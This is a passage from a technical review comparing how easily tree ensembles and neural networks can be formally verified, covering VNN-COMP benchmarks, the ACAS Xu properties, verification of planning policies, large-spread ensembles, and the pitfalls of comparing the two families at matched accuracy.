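To fix the problem, Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to consider all the classes at once. For boosted letter classifiers, this means searching 520 trees together instead of 40 at a time, and the average time rose from 0.02 to 0.15 seconds. On some random forests, though, the new method was faster.

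A competition with VNN-COMP's rules would probably have exposed the flaw if it included targeted attacks. In VNN-LIB, the property for the example would require a single input on which class 0 scores higher than both class 1 and class 2. A tool that answered "violated" would have to supply that input, and the organisers would see that the model predicted another class. Even at the lowest failure rate, 7%, 100 "violated" answers would score 930 − 1,050 = −120 points.

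A competition limited to ordinary local robustness, the property most experiments on tree verifiers test, would have missed the flaw. A competition could also have missed it if tools reported "holds" whenever their inputs failed. Someone would then have had to find a real counterexample, which is less likely if all the tools use the same method.

### What a tree track would need

A tree track could reuse much of VNN-COMP's setup. ONNX already has operators for tree ensembles, and ONNX Runtime, the program VNN-COMP uses to check counterexamples, can run them. Each verifier would need only one converter, instead of one for every other tool's format. VNN-LIB properties refer to a model's inputs and outputs, so they should need little change for trees. VNN-LIB 2.0 could also express sensitivity, which compares two inputs to the same ensemble.

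A competition for trees would need stricter rounding rules than one for networks. Near a threshold, a tiny change in a feature can send an input to another leaf and change the score a lot. VNN-COMP's output tolerance of 0.0001 would not cover this. The organisers would have to specify the number type and whether an input exactly at a threshold goes left or right.

The participants would also have to agree on models. A useful set would include random forests and boosted trees from several training libraries, some with few features and some with many, and some ensembles large enough to cause timeouts. Each model's accuracy should be reported, so that nobody wins by verifying models that are too simple to be useful. Testing each model at several values of epsilon would prevent tools from specialising in very small regions.

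Some instances should have known answers. Kantchelian and colleagues' NP-completeness proof already provides a way to build them from logical formulas, and these instances would be the tree version of SAT ReLU.

A competition for trees would need a manageable amount of computing. With a limit of 60 seconds per instance, six hours allows 360 instances, which is far fewer than the 10,000 digit images in the VoTE experiments but enough for a comparison. Tree verifiers also run well without GPUs. VoTE, Silva, Veritas and a MILP solver would make four tools, as many as the 2026 competition for neural network controllers had.

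Entering tree ensembles in VNN-COMP as neural networks would be less practical. Reproducing the jumps in an ensemble's output takes neurons with step activations instead of ReLUs, and current verifiers handle step activations poorly. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with such neurons, which output only −1 or 1. In 2026 the tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of its 45 instances but proved none.

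The database benchmark originally included a system in which one network selects which other network to run. Verifiers didn't support switching between networks, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the whole system.

### The lattice benchmark as a precedent

VNN-COMP already has a benchmark meant to compare specialised verifiers with general ones. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed it for two-level lattice networks. These networks compute several linear functions of the input, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest minimum. Verifiers designed for this structure can be very fast.

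The benchmark's networks have two inputs, one output and between 8 and 64 linear functions, with as many groups as linear functions. Ferlez generated the networks at random. The task is to determine whether the output stays above or below a random value when both inputs range from −2 to 2. In 2026 there were 32 instances, with about ten minutes allowed for each.

Five tools got all 32 right, including α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and SobolBox, whose "holds" answers are not proofs. CORA and Bright solved 31 each. But all the entrants were general verifiers, so the comparison Ferlez had in mind did not take place. The results show only that the best general tools can handle lattice networks of this size within ten minutes. A specialised verifier might still be much faster, but it could at best tie for first place because VNN-COMP gives no bonus for speed.

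The file format may also put some tools at a disadvantage. A lattice network consists of several parallel paths, but many verifiers accept only layered networks, so Ferlez stacks the paths into large layers whose weights are mostly zero. General verifiers have to process these layers, and specialised ones need information about the original groups.

A contest between tree and network verifiers would face the same problem, so each tool should receive its model in a form that preserves the structure it relies on. The organisers would also have to recruit specialised tools and record running times. Large-spread ensembles would be a good test for tree verifiers, because Calzavara and colleagues' verifier exploits their widely spaced thresholds, while Silva and MILP solvers can check the same models without relying on them.

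## Trees and networks verified on the same task

The fairest comparisons so far come from studies in which a tree ensemble and a neural network perform the same task and verifiers check the same properties on both. In most of these studies, researchers trained the ensemble (the student) to imitate a finished network (the teacher). The student's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it makes the same choice as the teacher. High fidelity means that the two models behave almost alike, but it doesn't explain why one is faster to verify. The cause may be the kind of model, the quality of the two verifiers, or how the researchers trained and selected the student.

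### A single tree that plays Pong

In the 2018 Pong experiment mentioned in the first section, Bastani and colleagues extracted the tree from a neural network by a form of imitation learning. The tree played the game, the network labelled the right move in each position that came up, and the tree learned from the growing set of labelled positions. The verifier that needed only seconds was an off-the-shelf SMT solver, according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani.

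General-purpose SMT solvers did badly on networks at the time. In the 2017 Reluplex experiments, the widely used solvers Z3 and CVC4 decided none of eight simple questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks within the four-hour limit. Neither solver handled ReLUs specially, so the contrast with trees reflects the solvers as well as the models.

The Pong result also concerns only one tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that single trees are good enough for harder tasks, so they turned to ensembles.

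### Ensembles trained on the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It uses 45 networks, each for a different region of the input space. The networks' training data are not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated examples from the networks themselves. For each network, they drew two million inputs uniformly at random from its region and recorded the advisory. If an advisory broke one of ten safety properties, they drew a new input to replace that example.

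They trained the boosted ensembles described earlier on half of the samples and measured over 95% fidelity on the other half. They used VoTE to check the ensembles against the ten properties that Reluplex had checked on the networks in 2017. The Reluplex times below are averages over the networks for which it reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, per network | Ensembles | VoTE, per ensemble |
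|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 hold, 4 undecided | 2.7 h | 45 hold | about 1 s |
| 2 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 38 min | 36 hold, 4 violated | about 1 s |
| 3 | 42 hold | 11 min | 42 hold | about 1 s |
| 4 | 42 hold | 5 min | 42 hold | about 1 s |
| 5 | Holds | 5.4 h | Holds | about 1 s |
| 6 | Holds | 50 h | Violated | about 1 s |
| 7 | Undecided | – | Violated | about 30 s |
| 8 | Violated | 11 h | Holds | 634 s |
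| 9 | Holds | 28 h | Violated | about 1 s |
| 10 | Holds | 5.5 h | Holds | about 1 s |

The largest gaps in the table are misleading because they occur where a property holds for one kind of model and not the other. Reluplex spent 50 hours on property 6 and 28 on property 9 because it had to prove that they hold for the network. The ensembles violate both, so VoTE only had to find a counterexample to each. The network violates property 8, while VoTE took over ten minutes to prove that the ensemble satisfies it.

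The differing answers come partly from the training data. Samples that violated a property were replaced, so the ensembles learned from cleaner data than the real networks would have supplied. This probably explains why only 4 of 40 ensembles violate property 2, compared with 35 of 36 networks. Removing every violation from the training data didn't guarantee safety, because seven of the checks on ensembles still found a violation. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani designed the experiment to find such violations and show that VoTE can handle varied properties, not to compare trees with networks.

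Property 1, the example from the first section, has a different problem. Its threshold for the "clear of conflict" score is on the scale of the networks' scores. The ensembles learned only which advisory is best, so their scores are on a different scale, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani don't explain how they converted the threshold. If the threshold is above any score an ensemble can give, the property holds trivially.

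The remaining properties, 3, 4, 5 and 10, concern only the ranking of the advisories. Both kinds of model satisfy them, so both verifiers had to find a proof. Replacing samples can't have changed much either, because a network that satisfies a property produces no samples that violate it. On these four properties, VoTE was about 300 to 20,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

### What better network verifiers did to the gap

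Most of that difference has since disappeared. Ladner and colleagues list the running time of every tool on every instance in the 2026 VNN-COMP. On the instances that appear to be properties 3 and 4, the verifier PyRAT usually took about a second and never much more than three. It also proved what appears to be property 1 on all 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on that property and left four networks undecided.

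The networks haven't changed since 2017, so this improvement of several hundred to several thousand times comes entirely from better algorithms and hardware. Current network verifiers take about as much elapsed time as VoTE on these properties.

Verifying the ensembles still takes less computing. VoTE used a single core, while PyRAT had a GPU and 32 virtual processors. VoTE's times also include starting the program and reading the model. A model with 200 trees, 1,024 leaves per tree and five scores per leaf contains about a million numbers, and reading them may take up much of the one-second run time. The competition's times evidently leave out start-up, since α,β-CROWN solved many instances in 0.3 seconds, far less than it needs to start.

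Verifying the networks doesn't require a GPU, however. The verifier nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and it solved 40 of the 45 instances of what appears to be property 3 in under a second each. It was less consistent on property 1, taking 77.5 seconds on the slowest network.

The network now looks easier to verify on property 8. The ensemble took 634 seconds, while three network verifiers solved every instance of this benchmark within the 116-second limit. However, finding the network's counterexample is probably easier than proving the property for the ensemble, and this version of VoTE dates from 2021. With a newer tree verifier on the same hardware as PyRAT, the ensemble might well be the easier model again.

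The networks are meant to compress a very large lookup table. Each network has about 13,000 weights and constants, while each ensemble stores roughly 77 times as many leaf scores, so an engineer who switched to trees for easier verification would lose much of the compression.

### How accuracy changes the price of verification

Ehlers had already verified a neural network on the task used for the vehicle-collision ensembles described earlier. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did not train or time a network themselves, so their study can't compare ensembles and networks directly. But it does show how strongly the result would depend on the accuracy that the ensemble has to match.

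| Ensemble | Accuracy | Time to check 3,000 test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted, 25 trees of depth 5 | 93.8% | 2 s |
| Boosted, 20 trees of depth 10 | 95.5% | 26 s |
| Boosted, 25 trees of depth 15 | 96.0% | 511 s |
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 20 | 94.5% | 2,520 s |

Among the boosted ensembles, the last 2.2 points of accuracy made verification about 250 times slower. The forest took almost 100 times as long as the second boosted ensemble and was less accurate. If a network with 94% accuracy took a minute to verify, trees would seem easier or harder to verify than the network depending on which ensemble the researcher picked.

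These times come from the older version of VoTE, and the newer one would probably narrow the differences. The ensembles also had an advantage in training. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated ten times as many examples as Ehlers had, because the amount of data limits how large a tree ensemble can grow.

### Verifying a policy over many steps

The most direct comparison concerns planning, where a policy repeatedly chooses an action until it reaches a goal. The verifier must check whether any sequence of the policy's decisions leads from a permitted start to an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, whereas local robustness concerns a single decision.

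Checking every state one by one is usually impractical, so the verifier groups them. Suppose a robot moves along positions 0 to 9. It starts anywhere from 0 to 3 and must never reach 9. Its policy moves right from positions 0 to 5 and from 8, and left from 6, 7 and 9. The verification could go like this:

1. The conditions "x ≤ 3" and "x = 9" sort the positions into three groups: 0–3, 4–8 and 9.
2. For each pair of groups, the verifier checks whether the policy can move the robot from one to the other in a single step. It can go from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9, so the groups form a path from the start to the unsafe position.
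3. No real run follows this path, because a robot that starts at 3 turns back at 6 and never gets to 8.
4. The verifier therefore adds the condition "x ≤ 6", which splits the middle group into 4–6 and 7–8. The policy never moves from 4–6 to 7–8, so no path remains and the policy is safe.

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann used this technique, called policy predicate abstraction, to prove neural policies safe. Each check in the second step is a small verification problem about the model. It determines whether one group contains a state where the model ranks a certain action highest and that action leads to the other group. For networks, the verifier Marabou solves these problems.

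In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) replaced Marabou with Veritas so that the same procedure works for tree ensembles. Only the model and the inner solver change, so this comparison is better controlled than the one for aircraft.

A step such as "the new position is the old position plus 1" links two variables, so it doesn't fit the box constraints that Veritas accepts. Jain and colleagues therefore add the new position as an extra feature and then add trees that penalize impossible combinations. If the ensemble's scores lie between −5 and 5, each extra tree subtracts 10 from the action's score for one forbidden pair of values, so the action can't score highest there. In the robot example, 9 of the 100 pairs of old and new positions are valid, and the other 91 each need a tree. The policies have only 5 to 30 trees,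 so Veritas often searches a much larger ensemble than the policy, and its times include this extra work.

### How the tree policies compared with their teachers

Jain and colleagues used three integer-valued tasks: stacking blocks, transporting packages by truck, and Beluga, which is based on the handling of aircraft parts at Airbus. In a fourth task, which has real-valued inputs, a small robot called Turtlebot must avoid obstacles. Each verification run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

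The tree policies' fidelity was close to 1.00 in almost all cases, and they matched their teachers' reward and goal-reaching rate. The exception was Beluga, where a good tree policy was sometimes hard to learn. With one further exception, the tree policies were faster to verify than their teachers, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the procedure proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, but timed out on the network after 12 hours.

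Part of the gap may come from how Jain and colleagues chose the students. For each teacher, they trained boosted ensembles and forests with different depths, numbers of trees and learning rates, with up to 60 combinations for boosting. They discarded any that simulations showed to be unsafe, kept the one with the highest reward and broke ties partly in favour of smaller ensembles. For the networks, they required a reward within 1% of the best network's but did not favour models that are easy to verify. A useful control would be to train small networks to imitate the same teachers and select them in the same way. If those were also much faster to verify, imitation and selection would explain part of the gap.

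High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a student gets the same safety result as its teacher. One of the two Turtlebot teachers drives into a wall, but its students turn away at the last step, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence. The verifier therefore had to find a dangerous run for the teacher but prove that its students have none.

The second exception on speed was a boosted policy for the truck task. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) suggests that the verification procedure, rather than the trees, caused this exception. Schubert and Höller verified the tree policies for the integer-valued tasks with a new method, but did not verify any networks. In the table, "solved" counts the policies that each method decided within 12 hours.

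| Task | Tree policies | Predicate abstraction | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 10 | All solved, 2–7 s | All solved, 2–4 s |
| 6 blocks | 4 | All solved, 19–3,153 s | All solved, 8–138 s |
| 8 blocks | 4 | 1 solved, 12,140 s | 2 solved, 10 s and 1,459 s |
| Truck | 2 | 1 solved, 1,075 s | 1 solved, 2 s |
| Truck with an extra feature | 4 | All solved, 8–12 s | All solved, 5–8 s |
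| Beluga | 6 | All solved, 5–26 s | All solved, 4 s or less |

The truck policy that took 1,075 seconds appears to be the exception. A different procedure, symbolic search, found the same policy unsafe in 2 seconds, over 500 times faster.

Symbolic search starts with the set of all permitted start states and repeatedly computes which states the policy can reach next. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. Schubert and Höller store large sets compactly as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once. A tree's threshold tests translate directly into such a diagram. The version in the table evaluates the ensemble only on states that the search has just reached.

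This method suits trees particularly well. A ReLU network's weighted sums would probably be much harder to turn into a compact diagram, which would be an advantage of trees as a model family. However, the method needs integer-valued features with fixed limits, so it could not handle Turtlebot in its current form.

The table also shows that these small tree policies become hard to verify as the task grows. Predicate abstraction took at most 7 seconds per policy with four blocks, but it solved only one of the four policies with eight blocks. None of these ensembles has more than 30 trees, so the number of possible situations probably matters more here than model size.

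### Separating the solver from the model

Jain and colleagues tested how much verification speed depends on the solver by replacing Veritas with Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi. Gurobi was about as fast as Veritas on the smallest block-stacking problems. In every other case, Veritas was at least ten times faster than either. A tree policy checked with a general solver would therefore lose much of its speed advantage over a network checked with Marabou, and perhaps all of it where the advantage was small.

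Network verification could improve in the same way. Marabou was designed for networks, but in the comparison of CPU verifiers described earlier, it solved far fewer digit instances at small epsilons than the best tool. The leading GPU verifiers might be much faster, but they would first have to handle the constraints that link a state to its successor and run thousands of small queries without a long start-up each time.

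One part of the experiments used the same tool, nuXmv, for both families. nuXmv is a general model checker, a program that verifies systems that change step by step, and was not designed for trees or networks. Its only success on the neural policies was finding unsafe runs in the truck task. On the tree policies, it was competitive with the Veritas-based method, which did better on only about half of the benchmarks. On Turtlebot, nuXmv failed for both families.

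nuXmv, a tool not specialized for either model family, could verify many of the tree ensembles but hardly any of the neural networks they were trained to imitate. This is the best evidence in these studies that the model family contributes to the gap. Ensembles are probably easier for the tool because they require comparing features with thresholds and adding constants, while networks require computing weighted sums through several layers. The result still depends on how the researchers translated each model into nuXmv's language.

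A MILP solver would allow a similar test with local robustness as the property, because both families have MILP encodings. Running the same solver on an ensemble and its teacher, with the same property and hardware, would remove the difference in solver quality. The encodings would still bias the comparison, since the solver's speed depends on how loose their relaxations are.

### Logical networks as a third kind of student

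Another 2026 study suggests that the advantage may not be specific to trees. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained students whose neurons compute logical formulas by combining true-or-false conditions with "and" or "or". A final layer adds up the weights of the formulas that are true. The output is therefore constant as long as the same conditions hold, much as an ensemble's output is constant for a given combination of leaves.

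The students imitated neural teachers on 26 planning benchmarks. Some learned only which action the teacher chose (classification), while others learned its score for every action (regression). The students' conditions either described single values, such as "x = 3", or came from the definition of the task, such as "x = y + 1". Each verification run had a 24-hour limit. For each row, Putrich and colleagues picked the student with the best verification result on each benchmark and used performance only to break ties.

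| Policy | Reached goal | Failed | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Classification, single values | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Classification, task conditions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Regression, single values | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Regression, task conditions | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Putrich and colleagues verified the student trees with Z3, a general solver, and the teacher networks with Marabou, which is built for neural networks, so a better solver can't easily explain why the students were faster to verify. In the two largest improvements, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds for the teacher to 43 for the student, and from 1,523 to 35.

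However, the conditions given to the student made a large difference. With single values, the regression students timed out on 21 benchmarks, as many as the neural teachers. Conditions from the task definition cut this to 10, because they shortened the average formula from 65 terms to 8. A tree that tests one feature at a time can use a condition such as "x = y + 1" only if the researcher adds it as a feature. The researcher could do the same for a network, so a fair comparison should give both models the same features.

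The table also shows why the comparison has to include performance. The regression students with task conditions had the fewest timeouts but reached the goal in only 57% of runs, against 83% for the teachers. The classification students with task conditions performed about as well as their teachers, with seven fewer timeouts. But almost all of their decided cases were "unsafe", and only one was a proof of safety.

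The 21 timeouts on the teacher networks also make these networks look harder to check than they were. Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs for 18 of them by simulation, so simulating before running the verifier would have left only three undecided.

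## Comparing speed at matched accuracy

The planning studies paired each tree ensemble with a network by training the ensemble to imitate it. The common view that trees are easier to verify is broader and usually concerns ordinary classification. Gerlach and colleagues write that exact verification is generally possible for decision trees, despite the computation it requires, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. Their experiments cover only trees, with at most 125 in a forest, while state-of-the-art networks are often enormous. Their statement can therefore be true and still not help someone choose a model for a particular task.

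That person needs to know whether trees are faster to verify for this task, at no cost in accuracy. The claim depends on four premises:

1. The ensemble and the network are equally good at the task.
2. The verifiers check the same property on both.
3. Each family gets its best verifier, on comparable hardware.
4. The comparison counts the instances that the verifiers leave undecided.

### What "equally good" can mean

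Two models can be matched on test accuracy, on certified accuracy or, when one imitates the other, on fidelity. The choice can change which model ranks higher, as it does for the boosted ensembles for handwritten digits that both VoTE and Silva verified. The model with 50 trees of depth 10 classifies 95.6% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 94.0% when each pixel may change by one grey level. With 150 trees, test accuracy rises to 96.7%, but certified accuracy falls to about 92%. VoTE took 2 seconds to check the test set on the smaller model and 6,795 seconds on the larger one.

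Suppose a network has a test accuracy of 96.7%, and a verifier takes ten minutes to check it on the same images. The 150-tree ensemble matches that test accuracy but takes 11 times as long to check, or 110 minutes. If we instead match a certified accuracy of 94%, the 50-tree ensemble is enough, and it takes a 300th of the network's time, or two seconds.

Equal test accuracy doesn't imply equal robustness, even within one model family. In 2019 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained a boosted ensemble of 50 trees of depth 10 that reached a test accuracy of 95.7%. Only 73.9% of its test images were robust to a change of one grey level, even though the changes had to stay within a 5-by-5 window. The Silva model of the same size was robust on 94.0% with every pixel free to change. Both models were trained with the CatBoost library, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani raised the learning rate, which sets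 how much each new tree contributes, to 0.5. The Silva model used the default. The difference in learning rate probably also explains the earlier result that VoTE took over 10,000 times as long on one boosted ensemble of this size as on another.

A more accurate model can be less robust. On the vehicle-collision task, raising the depth of a 25-tree forest from 10 to 20 increased test accuracy from 90.0% to 94.5% but reduced the share of robust test inputs from 50.3% to 29.6%.

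Matching models on certified accuracy also has a drawback, because undecided inputs lower a model's certified accuracy. The experiment would then match models partly on how hard they are to verify, which is what it is meant to measure.

Fidelity is the natural quantity to match when replacing an existing network, but the student's accuracy can still differ from the teacher's. If a teacher is 97% accurate and its student disagrees with it on exactly 5% of inputs, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Researchers also measure fidelity at sampled points, which gives little information about how close each point is to a boundary between classes. When choosing between two new models, it makes the most sense to match test accuracy and report certified accuracy as one of the results.

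### Accuracy on images

On image tasks, tree ensembles usually don't match the accuracy of neural networks. The digit models used to test VoTE and Silva are about 86% to 97% accurate, and the best ensemble in the 2019 experiments reached 96.4%. Ordinary convolutional networks exceed 99%.

A larger boosted ensemble can reach about 98% accuracy, but verification becomes slow well before that. Going from 100 to 150 trees raised accuracy from 96.2% to 96.7% and multiplied VoTE's total time by about 82, or roughly 9% per added tree, compounded. At that rate, about 26 extra trees would cancel a tenfold speed advantage over a neural network, and about 52 would cancel a hundredfold one.

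A researcher could instead match accuracy downwards, by choosing a network that is only 96.7% accurate. On digits, a network with one hidden layer of a few dozen neurons can reach about that accuracy. With changes of one grey level, most of those neurons would probably be stable, and a modern verifier should settle most images almost immediately. Trees would then have to be faster to verify than this small network, not just faster than the large image classifiers that give networks their reputation for being hard to verify.

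The choice of ensemble matters too. Three of the 2019 digit models are 95.7% or 95.8% accurate, yet their verification times differ by a factor of almost ten:

| Ensemble | Test accuracy | Robust images | VoTE's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, 50 trees of depth 10 | 95.7% | 73.9% | 159 s |
| Forest, 20 trees of depth 15 | 95.8% | 82.8% | 436 s |
| Boosted, 300 trees of depth 5 | 95.7% | 68.6% | 1,551 s |

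Someone who tried only one of these three could report its time as the time needed to verify trees at this accuracy. A fair comparison has to search each family for the model that is fastest to verify at the required accuracy.

In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein compared the certified accuracy of boosted trees and certified networks, but not their verification time. They trained the trees to resist attacks and reached a certified accuracy of 87.5% on digits at an epsilon of 0.3, and 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They considered these results competitive with provably robust convolutional networks of the time. Networks have since improved, and Ladner and colleagues list one with a certified accuracy of 35.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

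Many tree experiments avoid this gap by using only two classes. Calzavara and colleagues reduce the digit task to telling 2s from 6s and the clothing task to telling T-shirts from dresses. Boosted trees classify 99% of the digits and 97% of the clothing images correctly, so a network could be only slightly more accurate.

### Accuracy on tables

Trees have been more accurate than neural networks on tabular data, but their lead has narrowed. In 2025 Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced TabArena, a continually updated benchmark for tabular models. They found that boosted trees were still strong, but that neural networks had caught up when they got more training time and several were combined. On smaller data sets, tabular foundation models did best. These are networks, usually transformers, already trained on a large number of other tables, many of them synthetic.

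The methods that let neural networks match tree ensembles in accuracy also make them harder to verify. To prove a property of the average of eight networks, a verifier must handle all of their neurons at once. A foundation model is harder still, because it typically has millions of parameters and takes the training table as input along with each new row. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN still left 77 of their 200 instances undecided in 2026.

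The networks that match or beat trees on a tabular dataset may therefore be too complex to verify, while a plain ReLU network that verifiers can handle may be less accurate. Where that happens, trees are the better choice for anyone who needs a proof, because they are the more accurate of the verifiable models. This doesn't show that trees are faster to verify at equal accuracy, which is still an open question for datasets where a small ReLU network does as well as boosted trees.

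### Whether the property is the same

Experiments on digits can test very different properties. The table converts each epsilon into grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Experiments on digits | Models | Largest change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VoTE and Silva | Forests and boosted trees | 1 |
| König and colleagues | Networks | 1 to 10 |
| Calzavara and colleagues, forests | Ordinary and large-spread forests | 1.3 to 3.8 |
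| Calzavara and colleagues, boosted trees | Ordinary and large-spread boosted trees | 2.6 to 7.7 |
| Fully connected networks in earlier VNN-COMPs | Networks | 7.7 and 12.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Boosted trees trained to resist attacks | 51 |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | Boosted trees trained to resist attacks | 77 |

Some results for tree ensembles cover large changes, of 51 and 77 grey levels, but those ensembles were trained for robustness. The fastest exact results for ordinary ensembles used a change of one grey level, the smallest that König and colleagues allowed for networks.

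Calzavara and colleagues measured how much epsilon matters by checking the same ordinary boosted ensembles at three values of it. They had tuned these ensembles for accuracy, with up to 500 trees and 256 leaves per tree. They gave Silva ten seconds per input, and some inputs remained undecided, so certified accuracy is a range.

| Task | Epsilon | Undecided | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
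| T-shirts or dresses | 0.005 | about 2% | 92–94% |
| T-shirts or dresses | 0.010 | about 24% | 69–93% |
| T-shirts or dresses | 0.015 | about 42% | 47–89% |
| 2s or 6s | 0.01 | 0% | 98% |
| 2s or 6s | 0.02 | about 4% | 91–95% |
| 2s or 6s | 0.03 | about 20% | 75–95% |
| Web spam | 0.0004 | about 16% | 82–98% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | about 26% | 71–97% |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | about 36% | 61–97% |

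On the clothing images, raising epsilon from 1.3 to 3.8 grey levels increased the undecided share from about 2% to about 42% for the same model. A result for trees at one grey level therefore can't be used to predict how they would do at the 8 or 13 grey levels used in network benchmarks.

On tabular data, the same epsilon can represent different perturbation sizes for networks and tree ensembles. Researchers usually rescale each feature before training a network, so an epsilon of 0.1 may be a tenth of a standard deviation for the network but a tenth of the original unit for the ensemble. To compare the two, researchers have to convert the region back to the original units or build the rescaling into the network's first layer.

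Categorical columns can also bias the comparison. Suppose a column is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. With an epsilon of 0.1, the verifier has to consider values such as 0.9, which no applicant can have. A tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.9 like 1, while a network's output may change. The ensemble then looks more robust and easier to verify because of impossible inputs. Holding such columns constant, or allowing only valid values, removes the bias.

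### What it costs to make a model easy to verify

Researchers can train both tree ensembles and neural networks to be easier to verify. For tree ensembles, the large-spread condition described earlier requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice epsilon apart. How much accuracy the ensemble loses depends on how training enforces this condition.

If some of a forest's thresholds are still too close together at the end, the pruning algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues moves them apart by random amounts. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each, so that trees from different groups never share a feature.

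For boosted trees, the condition applies during training. When a tree uses a threshold, the algorithm bars later trees from using nearby thresholds on the same feature. Later trees can then compensate for what earlier ones could not express. Training may stop early if too few thresholds remain.

The next table compares the two methods on ensembles of 101 trees. The boosted results come from a later version of the paper by Calzavara and colleagues. Each cell gives test accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

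| Task and epsilon | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s or 6s, 0.015 | 99%, 62–72% | 99%, 94% | 99%, 99% |
| T-shirts or dresses, 0.015 | 96%, 50–52% | 92%, 89% | 97%, 88% |
| Malware, 0.015 | 98%, 78% | 88%, 88% | Not tested |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94%, 81% | 85%, 82% | 97%, 96% |

On malware, the large-spread forest has ten points lower test accuracy than the ordinary one but ten points higher certified accuracy. Whether the restriction is worth it depends on how often attackers alter their files to avoid detection.

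Boosting removes most of the accuracy loss from requiring a large spread. Calzavara and colleagues tuned ordinary and large-spread boosted ensembles separately, and the two had the same test accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, at all nine settings in the earlier table of undecided shares. The large-spread ensembles lost at most three points when the limit was on the number of changed features or the sum of the changes.

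Those data sets have at least 254 features, which makes it easier to keep thresholds from different trees apart. With few features, the restriction could be much tighter. Suppose 15 features each range from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 0.05. Thresholds from different trees must then be more than 0.1 apart, so at most 10 trees can use any one feature. If every tree tests five different features, the ensemble can have at most 30 trees.

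Calzavara and colleagues did test two smaller spam-detection tables, one describing Twitter accounts with 15 features and the other describing links posted on Twitter with 25. Large-spread ensembles lost at most two points of accuracy, and checking a property on a whole test set took 1 to 12 seconds. These properties differ from ordinary local robustness. One, for example, limits how far the score can move when an attacker changes a single feature that is easy to manipulate. No existing verifier could check these properties directly on ordinary boosted trees, so there is no speed comparison.

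The speedups reported earlier for large-spread boosted trees come from ensembles matched on size rather than accuracy. For the timing experiment, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. There was no speedup on one task, telling 2s from 6s at an epsilon of 0.01, where Silva took 1 second for 500 images on the ordinary ensemble and the specialised verifier took 13 seconds on the large-spread one.

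Certified training lowers neural networks' accuracy much more on colour photographs. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues list standard-width networks trained to be verifiable, which reach 83.5% for an epsilon of 2/255 and 57.2% for 8/255. Some of this loss comes from requiring robustness at all, not from making it easy to prove. Certified training also doesn't guarantee how long verification will take, as the timeouts on these networks showed, whereas large-spread boosted trees are guaranteed to be verifiable in polynomial time for box-shaped regions.

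Large-spread trees lose little accuracy on two-class tasks with greyscale images or tables, but the CIFAR-10 networks have to separate ten classes of photographs. These results therefore don't show that the trees are the better choice for photographs. Comparing the accuracy losses would require applying both kinds of training to the same data with the same epsilon.

### The best verifier for each family

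The third premise is the easiest to satisfy, because researchers can run several verifiers and keep the fastest answer for each instance, but few have done this for trees. Calzavara and colleagues relied on Silva for box-shaped regions, though Veritas might have decided some of the inputs that Silva could not. Gerlach and colleagues switched off preprocessing in their open-source solver, SCIP, and set it to find any valid attack instead of the smallest one. A commercial solver might still have been faster.

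Tuning can favour networks, because teams in VNN-COMP have weeks to adjust their tools to known benchmarks, while tree verifiers mostly run with default settings. Both kinds of verifier should get the same tuning time, on instances that don't count towards the result.

Hardware can favour either tree ensembles or neural networks, depending on how speed is measured. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cut VoTE's time for 150 trees from 6,795 seconds to 282 by using 32 cores, so a GPU verifier should be compared with a whole multi-core machine of the same price. For a user with only one question, the relevant measure is how long the answer takes, and extra cores help less with that.

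### Counting undecided instances

Timeouts are a problem for tree ensembles as well as networks, as the undecided shares of up to 42% for ordinary boosted ensembles show. Longer time limits don't always help. Calzavara and colleagues ran Silva on an ordinary forest of 101 trees of depth 6 that classified images as 2s or 6s, with an epsilon of 0.015. The test set contained about 4,200 images.

| Limit per image | Undecided images |
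|---|---|
| 1 s | 434 |
| 60 s | 190 |
| 120 s | 168 |
| 180 s | 166 |
| 600 s | 166 |

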